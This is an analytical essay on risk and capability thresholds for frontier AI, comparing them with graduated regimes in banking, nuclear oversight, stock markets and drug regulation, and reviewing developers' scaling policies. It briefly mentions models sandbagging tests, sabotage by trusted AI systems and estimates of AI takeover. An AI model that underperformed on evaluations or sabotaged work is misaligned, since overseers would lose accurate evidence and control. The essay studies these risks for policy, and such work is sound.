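A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help. A risk threshold is a stated probability and size of harm that a developer must not exceed, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but that capability thresholds are more useful for now because people can test for capabilities.

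Harm depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on the number of attackers, their skill and the defences of their targets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. It then scales AI's contribution by how accessible the model is, with a public API counting as 1, vetted access as less, and open weights as possibly more.

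On their central assumptions, a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime if anyone could use it through an API. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of that level to cut the added damage to $1 billion. Many of the inputs are their own guesses, and the total leaves out any benefit to defenders. But one model, with one set of test scores, can be on either side of a risk threshold depending on who may use it, and that matters more than the exact figures.

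Most regimes still use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can measure it. They can test a model's hacking ability in days, but nobody can observe the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Estimating risk is also hard because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that relying on capability makes safeguards harder to justify when nobody has tied them to a particular accident.

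Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, then models how an ability could lead to harm and finds the level of ability at which the harm would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers test for. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once its model is finished, that the risk is acceptable after all. The company could still bias its risk estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps of an attack.

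When AI worsens an existing danger, they also prefer to count only the added risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this fails to catch accumulated risk if the baseline keeps moving. A developer that allows each model to be 10% riskier than the last will have more than doubled the risk after eight models without breaking its rule. Measuring every model against the same baseline year avoids this.

### When a measure is worth its cost

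Suppose that in any given week there is a probability p of a harmful event, which would cost L. Leaving the model alone then costs p × L a week on average. A measure that prevents a share r of such events, at a weekly cost of C, changes the average to (1 − r) × p × L + C. That total is lower than p × L when

p × r × L > C

The measure is therefore worth taking once p exceeds C ÷ (r × L). The best of several measures is the one with the largest net gain, p × r × L − C. The cost C must include both the developer's lost revenue and the benefits that users lose, such as the model's help in finding software flaws for defenders.

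In an invented example, a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack costing $50 billion. Capability gating would prevent 60% of such attacks at a cost of $20 million a week, and suspension would prevent 95% at $150 million a week. Gating is worth its cost when the weekly risk of an attack exceeds $20 million ÷ (0.6 × $50 billion), or about 0.07%. Suspension would prevent a further 35% of attacks for an extra $130 million a week, so it is better than gating when the weekly risk exceeds $130 million ÷ (0.35 × $50 billion), or about 0.74%.

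| Weekly risk | Average weekly loss with no measure | Net gain from gating | Net gain from suspension | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $25 million | −$5 million | −$126 million | Neither |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $10 million | −$103 million | Gating |
| 0.5% | $250 million | $130 million | $88 million | Gating |
| 1% | $500 million | $280 million | $325 million | Suspension |
| 2% | $1 billion | $580 million | $800 million | Suspension |

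If the only alternative is doing nothing, suspension becomes worthwhile at a weekly risk of about 0.32%. A regulator who ignored intermediate measures would therefore suspend the model at a weekly risk of 0.5% and lose over $40 million a week compared with gating. The thresholds look low because they are weekly. A risk of 0.74% a week comes to about 32% over a year.

### Uncertainty and irreversible harm

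When p is uncertain, the response team should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by how likely each one is. A few high values can dominate this average. Suppose the team thinks that weekly risks of 0.01% and 2% are equally likely. The average is about 1%, which is high enough to justify suspension, although there is a 50% chance that the model needs no restriction.

Suspending the model under that uncertainty yields an average net gain of about $327 million a week. If the team knew which value was right, it would suspend the model in one case and leave it alone in the other, for an average gain of $400 million a week. The team should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, $73 million, for each week sooner that a decisive test settles the question. Great uncertainty is a reason to combine urgent testing with a strict measure that the developer can easily lift.

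The rule also treats one $50 billion loss as equal to 2,500 weeks of gating. That is reasonable for damage that people can insure against and repair, but less so for mass deaths or an engineered disease that keeps spreading, where the first failure leaves no chance to correct the policy. A regulator can allow for this by raising L. If L is $500 billion, both thresholds fall tenfold, to about 0.007% and 0.07%. But if the regulator treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any cost, and the regulator can no longer use the rule to choose between measures. A direct limit on the probability of such harms is more workable.

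### Leaving time to act

A trigger at the danger level is too late, because the model keeps improving while people test it and install safeguards. If its measured ability doubles every D weeks and the response takes T weeks, ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in the meantime. The trigger therefore has to be no higher than

trigger = danger level × 2^(−T/D)

With a doubling time of 13 weeks and a response time of 10 weeks, the trigger is 2^(−10/13), or about 59% of the danger level. If the developer tests every six weeks, a model might cross the trigger just after a test, so T becomes 16 weeks and the trigger falls to 43%. A developer that can install safeguards in two weeks because it prepared them in advance could leave a model unrestricted for longer, until it reaches 90% of the danger level.

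The formula needs a scale on which doubling makes sense, such as the length of task a model can complete, because a test score of 80% can't double. The formula also assumes steady growth, but some abilities appear suddenly. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the whole attack in any of ten attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

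The average number of attack steps completed rose from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. If 22 steps is the danger level, a trigger at 59% of that would be 13 steps, which Opus 4.6 had already passed. That trigger would have given Anthropic about two months' notice, while a trigger on completed attacks would have given none.

### "Confirmed" and "cannot be ruled out"

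A threshold also needs a standard of proof. OpenAI acted on Astra before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that level, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. On that evidence, OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

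A demanding standard of proof requires an earlier trigger. Waiting for the confirmation on 1 September would have taken another 25 days. Adding those days to the ten weeks in the example above would lower the trigger from 59% of the danger level to just under half.

The cost-benefit rule shows how much evidence each measure needs. In the invented example, suppose a model at the Critical level carries a weekly risk of 2% and a model below it carries none. Gating is worth imposing once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds about 3%, and suspension is better than gating once that chance exceeds about 37%. "Cannot be ruled out" is therefore a sensible standard for gating but too weak for suspension, while "confirmed", if it means something like 95% certainty, is too strict for both.

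The weaker standard is seriously flawed because testers can almost never rule anything out. By the usual statistical method, a model that fails all ten attempts at a task might still have a true success rate of up to 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row. Unless the framework states in advance how many failures are enough, a cautious company could restrict every model indefinitely, and a less cautious one could declare the danger ruled out after a handful of failed attempts.

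Anterola and colleagues suggest a trigger that fires when a model's success rate on the network attack is distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed beforehand. They want to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run, but their condition still allows this, because the lower end of the range they calculate is above zero after a single success. Requiring several successes would be better for a severe measure.

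### A lower threshold for stepping down

If the same threshold is used to impose and lift restrictions, chance will keep moving a model back and forth. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 20% is tested monthly, with ten attempts per test, and is restricted whenever it succeeds at least twice. It will be restricted after about 62% of tests, and 47% of consecutive pairs of tests will disagree. Customers would gain or lose access every couple of months even though the model hadn't changed.

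Suppose two successes still trigger the restriction, but the developer lifts it only after two tests in a row with no successes. Any given pair of tests has about a 1% chance of lifting the restriction by luck. A weak model, with a success rate of 1%, has about an 82% chance of passing both tests.

Sandbagging also makes a low score weak evidence for stepping down, and a finished model rarely becomes less able. More often, its surroundings change, as when the developer improves a filter or software companies fix flaws that the model could exploit. The case for stepping down should therefore rest mainly on evidence that such changes have lowered p. A very wide gap between the two thresholds keeps restrictions in place long after they stop being worthwhile. The gap should be about as wide as the noise in the test requires.

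### A limit of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require each company to keep its existential risk below about 1% a month. Existential risk here means the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity or drives it extinct. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The paper also suggests simpler rules about how companies use their computing power.

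The group offers the figure as an illustration. It assumes that companies working at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover along the way. It guesses that regulation could cut this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 0.94% risk in each adds up to a total risk of about 40%. The group would set the maximum somewhat above this average, because the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

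But 18 months is how long it would take at full speed, and the policy is meant to slow companies down. If the period stretched to 30 months, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60% instead of 40%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57% per company. Any monthly limit should therefore come with a limit on total risk.

The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation, where the chance of a catastrophic failure must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, an aircraft flying nonstop for a month would have about a one in 1.4 million chance of catastrophic failure. The proposed limit for AI companies allows a roughly 14,000 times higher risk of a far worse outcome.

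The gap exists because the aviation limit reflects what the public should have to tolerate, while the AI Futures Project started from what it thinks the United States could achieve alone while a rival keeps developing AI. Koessler and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning between companies, because each developer can justify being reckless if it takes its competitors' recklessness as given. A government that adopted the 1% limit should describe it as the best it thinks it can do and, as the AI Futures Project recommends, tighten it if China agrees to similar rules.

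### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such figures in policy because a probability needs past cases or a reliable theory behind it. Insurers have millions of car accidents to work from, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones. Forecasters of AI takeover have neither, they argue, so their numbers are guesses. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters. The AI experts' higher estimates were at least a hundred times the specialist forecasters' lower ones.

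A forecaster's good track record does not solve the problem, because it comes from more common events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a hundred million scored forecasts to show that a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% is worse than one who always gives the true probability. They add that a government owes people more than a guess as justification for restricting their freedom.

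*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions. This works for near-term events, such as when a model will pass a given test, but it does not answer the point about rare ones. A reader raised a stronger objection under the original essay, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would make things worse. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable every time they release a model, without writing it down.

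The objection is also weaker for misuse than for takeover, because cybercrime has victims who can be counted. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold range is wide, but much narrower than a hundredfold one.

Officials often do not need a precise probability to make the decision. The US government's budget office, quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), tells agencies that cannot put a value on a rule's benefits to work out how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to break even. In the invented example, officials would ask only whether the weekly risk is plausibly above 0.07%, and then whether it is plausibly above 0.74%.

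Suppose the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 1%, which covers both lines. Doing nothing could then be up to $325 million a week worse than the best choice, suspension up to $145 million worse, and gating up to $45 million worse. Gating is therefore the safest choice for someone who trusts no estimate within that range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they also want policies to do some good even if the risk is negligible. Gating fails that test, because at negligible risk it wastes nearly $20 million a week. Heightened monitoring is more likely to pass, since it also catches ordinary fraud and abuse.

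## What tiered responses in banking, nuclear power, markets and medicine show

Nobody has run a graduated regime for frontier AI long enough to learn whether its thresholds work. Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors, stock exchanges and drug regulators have run graduated regimes in their own fields for decades, and AI regulators can learn from some of their failures.

### Banks and the late signal

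When an American bank fails, a federal fund repays its insured depositors. During the bank failures of the 1980s, supervisors often noticed that a bank was in trouble and let it keep operating. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases for *Bank Supervision* (1991) and judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. Later that year Congress created prompt corrective action, which sorts banks by their capital and requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts.

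GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the capital ratios that applied during the financial crisis. The first two compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the third compares it with all assets. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
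| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank is undercapitalised if any one of its capital ratios is too low. For example, a fast-growing bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised because of the last one. Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 requirements and added another ratio, but the structure is the same.

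An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and supervisors must generally close a critically undercapitalised one within 90 days. Between those two stages, supervisors have some discretion. They can make a bank dismiss its managers or, if its practices are unsafe, treat it as though it were in a lower capital category after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing.

The 2008 crisis was the first serious test of the process. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, and only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without going through the process, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the process seemed to reduce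 losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That comparison probably understates the benefit, because it covers only banks that failed. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. They also said the 90-day deadline gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raises their bids.

GAO mainly blamed the use of capital as the signal, because capital falls only after loans go bad and the bank records the losses. In early 2007, bad loans were 1.29% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.64% at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%, and most of the failures were still to come. GAO had already described capital as a lagging indicator in 1991. GAO (2007) repeated the warning just before the crisis, while finding that regulators were generally applying the rules correctly. Even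 so, the rules did not prompt timely action.

Supervisors had better information than the capital measure that triggered action. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases supervisors still took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. Banks have also failed faster since then. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when its customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed it the next morning.

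### Nuclear plants and their colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. Plant operators report quarterly on performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. UCS (2011), a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, counted nearly 20 indicators across seven areas of safety and security, which the NRC calls cornerstones.

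Every indicator and finding is rated Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate or Red for high. For problems that could lead to a reactor accident, the colour has traditionally depended on how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is Green, up to one in 100,000 is White, up to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything more is Red. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds of this kind for AI.

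The colours determine a plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. The entry rules below come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which took effect in May.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Green, apart from White findings that the operator identified itself | Ordinary inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | The operator investigates the cause, and inspectors check its work |
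| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, and a meeting between a senior regional official and the plant's management |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | An improvement plan, a much larger inspection, an outside review of safety culture and a letter of commitments |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

Staff who want to depart from the matrix need approval from the agency's most senior staff official, who must inform the commissioners. The matrix still leaves a lot to judgement. In Column 4 only the letter of commitments is mandatory, and the NRC decides whether to add orders. Column 5 has no numerical trigger.

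Judgement also affects the colours. On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons. The accident killed one person and affected safety equipment on both units. Almost a year later, the NRC (2014) gave a preliminary rating of Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2, but the final rating was Yellow for both. A Red finding would have put Unit 1 straight into Column 4, whereas one Yellow meant Column 3.

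Inspectors then found the plant's flood barriers in poor condition, and in January 2015 the NRC (2015) rated that problem Yellow for both units as well. Each unit then had two Yellow findings, so the NRC moved both to Column 4 on 4 March 2015, 23 months after the accident.

They left Column 4 in June 2018. The plant's owner, Entergy, had first agreed to corrective actions, which the NRC listed in a letter and inspectors had to verify. NRC rules require such a letter to make the conditions for leaving Column 4 as clear and objective as possible. A plant stays there until it has met them, even if the NRC has closed every finding that put it there, and the agency can continue some extra oversight for up to two years afterwards. The NRC asks for evidence that the operator has fixed the cause, which addresses the previous section's concern that a better test result is weak evidence for lifting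 a restriction.

The overall record looks good. An NRC commissioner cited falling numbers of unplanned shutdowns, findings above Green, and events that could have led to an accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 and the other five in Column 2 at the end of 2025. But the matrix is only partly responsible, since plants also added emergency equipment after the Fukushima accident. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose ratings had been Green, found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

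The NRC has loosened the regime. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) lists new entry criteria for Columns 2, 3 and 4. Under the 2023 edition of NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, three White results at once in the same area were enough to put a plant in Column 3, but a plant can now have any number of them and stay in Column 2.

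Suppose three White problems each add four in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. If the risks simply add up, the total is 12 in a million, which would be rated Yellow if it came from a single problem. The old rule added risks together crudely, and the new one no longer does this. The NRC argues that 25 years of better performance justify concentrating on larger problems. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned in September whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its many changes. Fewer inspections will also make that effect harder to assess, because they will find fewer problems.

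### Trading halts and the rush to get out first

Stock exchanges use the most automatic of these regimes. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. None of the halts requires a human decision, which matters when prices fall that far in minutes.

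The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, and the index never fell 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design the system, though, and four halts with nothing to compare them with are weak evidence. Still, the halts clearly did not set off a collapse like the one in China in 2016.

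China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days, and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt as prices near the threshold.

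In the magnet effect, a shareholder who sees prices down 5% and expects the market to close at 7% will want to sell before then. Each sale pushes prices closer to 7%, which gives other shareholders more reason to hurry. China left two percentage points between its steps, compared with six in the United States, so nervous shareholders had little time to wait. It is unclear how much of the selling the magnet effect caused, though, because investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January.

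A nearby threshold had the opposite effect on banks, which kept extra capital to avoid it. A bank largely controls its own capital and suffers if it falls below the threshold. A single shareholder can't stop the market from falling 7%, and gains by selling before everyone else.

An AI regime has to deal with both kinds of behaviour. A developer is much like a bank, so a regulator should publish the triggers well in advance so that the developer can avoid them. The model's users are more like shareholders. If a company announces on Monday that it will block a model's hacking abilities on Friday, anyone who wants to misuse them has four days to do so. Restrictions on public access should therefore take effect when the company announces them, with private warnings only for customers such as hospitals that need time to switch to a fallback.

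### Medicines

Drug regulators start with tight restrictions. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at safety. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. Together, these rates imply that only 6 or 7% of drugs entering Phase 1 get through all three phases, so good early results are a poor guide to the final outcome.

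Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one in 10,000 patients, the chance that it kills at least one of the 3,000 patients taking it in a trial is about 26% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Companies therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval.

During a trial, the company must tell the FDA within seven days about any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. FDA staff impose a clinical hold if they judge that participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, but no fixed number of deaths triggers one. They can impose the hold by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees.

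This procedure would suit AI better than most of what banks and nuclear plants use. An official can act on the day of an incident but then faces a deadline, so a hold does not continue just because nobody has reviewed it.

The FDA restricts the distribution of some approved drugs. Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia but can destroy neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. For years, American pharmacies could supply it only to patients in a registry who had recent blood tests. Doctors tested patients weekly for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Monitoring therefore became lighter as patients got through the period of highest risk, without anyone having to argue for it case by case. For most patients, a normal count was at least 1,500 neutrophils per microlitre. The guidance was generally to interrupt treatment if the count fell below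 1,000, and to stop it and normally not restart if the count fell below 500.

Regulators know little about whether such programmes work. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 49 risk programmes for drugs, some of them much less strict than clozapine's. By the FDA's own assessment, only seven had met all their goals, and nearly half of the companies' reports lacked information that the agency had asked for. In 2025 the FDA abolished the clozapine registry after concluding that doctors could manage the risk without it and that the paperwork was keeping patients from a drug they needed. Anyone who limits an AI model to vetted users should record from the start how many legitimate users the vetting turns away and how much misuse it stops, because there will be no good way to decide when to end the vetting without those figures.

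### Severe measures behind mild ones

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives a general account of why graduated enforcement might work. It describes a pyramid of responses with persuasion at its wide base. If a company does not cooperate, regulators move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They move back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know that tougher penalties will follow if they keep refusing to cooperate.

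A little arithmetic shows the reasoning. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company c, the fine for breaking it is f, and the regulator follows the fine with a suspension with probability q, at a cost to the company of s. A company that cares only about money will comply if

c < f + q × s

If compliance costs a company $20 million and the fine is $1 million, the fine alone is too small to make compliance worthwhile. But if a suspension would cost the company $500 million, a 4% chance of one is enough. The fine's effect therefore depends on how likely the company thinks a suspension is.

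In the 1991 banking review, a cooperative approach combined with wide discretion often left problems unsolved, while forceful enforcement typically improved banks' condition. Regulators may have reserved forceful enforcement for banks that could still improve, so this does not prove that the enforcement caused the improvement.

The value of q also depends on which firm is being threatened. Some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time, which means a lower q for the banks that could do the most damage. Leading AI developers could be in the same position once hospitals and government agencies depend on their models. The US government's export controls of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, raised q for every American developer. A threat is also more believable when carrying it out would harm the public less,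 so preparing fallback systems helps a regulator even if it never orders a suspension.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raise several objections to the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). Climbing it step by step is inappropriate where the risk is catastrophic, and the regulator may have to start near the top. Some companies break rules because of competition or their own culture, and respond little to the regulator. A regulator may also lack the legal power or political support to escalate. All three objections apply to frontier AI. A developer racing several rivals may care more about losing its lead than about any fine. The pyramid is also a theory about willingness to comply, so it helps little when a developer is willing but doesn't know how to make its model safe.

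### Automatic steps and judgement

Congress made the regulatory steps for banks automatic because supervisors had been too lenient when they had discretion. But the signal chosen to trigger the automatic steps came too late, and supervisors who could have acted earlier often did not.

Early signals are usually too noisy for severe automatic steps. GAO built a statistical model from bad loans, earnings and other warning signs. For banks that later failed without ever triggering the capital rules, the model estimated an average risk of failure of about 20% over the next year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Since about four in five banks with a 20% risk will survive the year, closing them all would be a mistake, but it makes sense to examine them all immediately and stop them taking on new risks.

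For AI, this suggests making the early, mild steps automatic. A jump in hacking scores should trigger heightened monitoring (level 1), and a confirmed jump should trigger capability gating (level 2). Officials should be able to impose a higher level immediately, as bank supervisors can when they downgrade an unsafe bank. Imposing a lower level than the rule requires should need a senior official's signature and written reasons, as the NRC requires for departures from its matrix. Suspension should remain a matter of judgement in most cases, but the decision should have a deadline, because a regulator can be too lenient by waiting.

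Someone also needs the power to switch off a trigger that is making things worse. China's regulator switched one off within four days, which limited the damage.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

GAO could test its warning signs against 295 bank failures, but AI regulators have no past catastrophes to test theirs on. The nuclear industry has also had few meltdowns, so it studies near misses and calculates how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine into an accident. AI regulators can collect near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but they have no comparable way to estimate the probability of disaster from them. Until they do, AI thresholds should have an expiry date, so that officials have to justify them again in light of new evidence.

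AI also changes much faster. A drug in Phase 3 is the same molecule as in Phase 1, and a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about nine models in the 23 months between the accident at Arkansas Nuclear One and the plant's move to Column 4. If restrictions applied to a single model, the developer could escape them by releasing the next one. Restrictions should therefore carry over to each successor until the developer meets the written conditions for lifting them.

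All four regimes rely on being able to stop the activity. Officials can close a bank, shut down a reactor, halt trading or withdraw a drug. They cannot recall published model weights, so the evidence required before publication should be at least as strong as a drug regulator would want for a medicine it could never withdraw.

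## How developers' frameworks tie capabilities to safeguards

The most detailed rules for restricting frontier models come from the companies that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards required for each, and two Chinese organisations have published one jointly. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish similar documents.

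### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what such models would need. It also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this promise. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause.

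The first version of Anthropic's policy also required the company to test its models every three months and keep a sixfold buffer, so that a model with six times the effective computing power would still fall short of the next threshold. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, the buffer would last about ten months.

Anthropic abandoned both numbers within little more than a year. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer because nobody could predict it with confidence. The longer interval was defensible, since rushed tests are worse, but it left more to the company's judgement.

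Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The new protections included classifiers on requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, and stronger defences against theft of the weights. On the ladder, the classifiers are capability gating for the public (level 2), and the exemptions are restricted access to the blocked abilities (level 4). Anthropic (2026) judged that it had put these protections in place at reasonable cost, and that having to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers.

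Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them that access. This reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can put little trust in a requirement that a company can change so soon before it applies.

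### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor the slower laboratory trials could establish that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but a company has a weak case to make to others when it is unsure whether it has crossed one.

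The higher levels also looked unattainable for a single company. The research organisation RAND has a five-step scale for protecting model weights, and it describes the top step, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Instead, it split the policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the second part unilaterally. The version in the table took effect in July.

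| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth step |
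| Sabotage by a trusted AI system that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, above all on AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, and test models for dangerous tendencies | Protection against state-backed thieves and the company's own chief executive, and evidence that the models lack dangerous goals |

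Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clarifies some of these phrases. The well-funded group in the second row is something like a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic compares this group's chances with those of a team that has only AI models from 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the problem Ziosi and colleagues identified, in which each model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

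The table doesn't cover hacking, the capability that led to both the export controls of June 2026 and the Critical rating of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic did restrict its Mythos models to trusted partners, so it can impose safeguards that the table doesn't require, but a regulator who copied the table would need to add a row for hacking.

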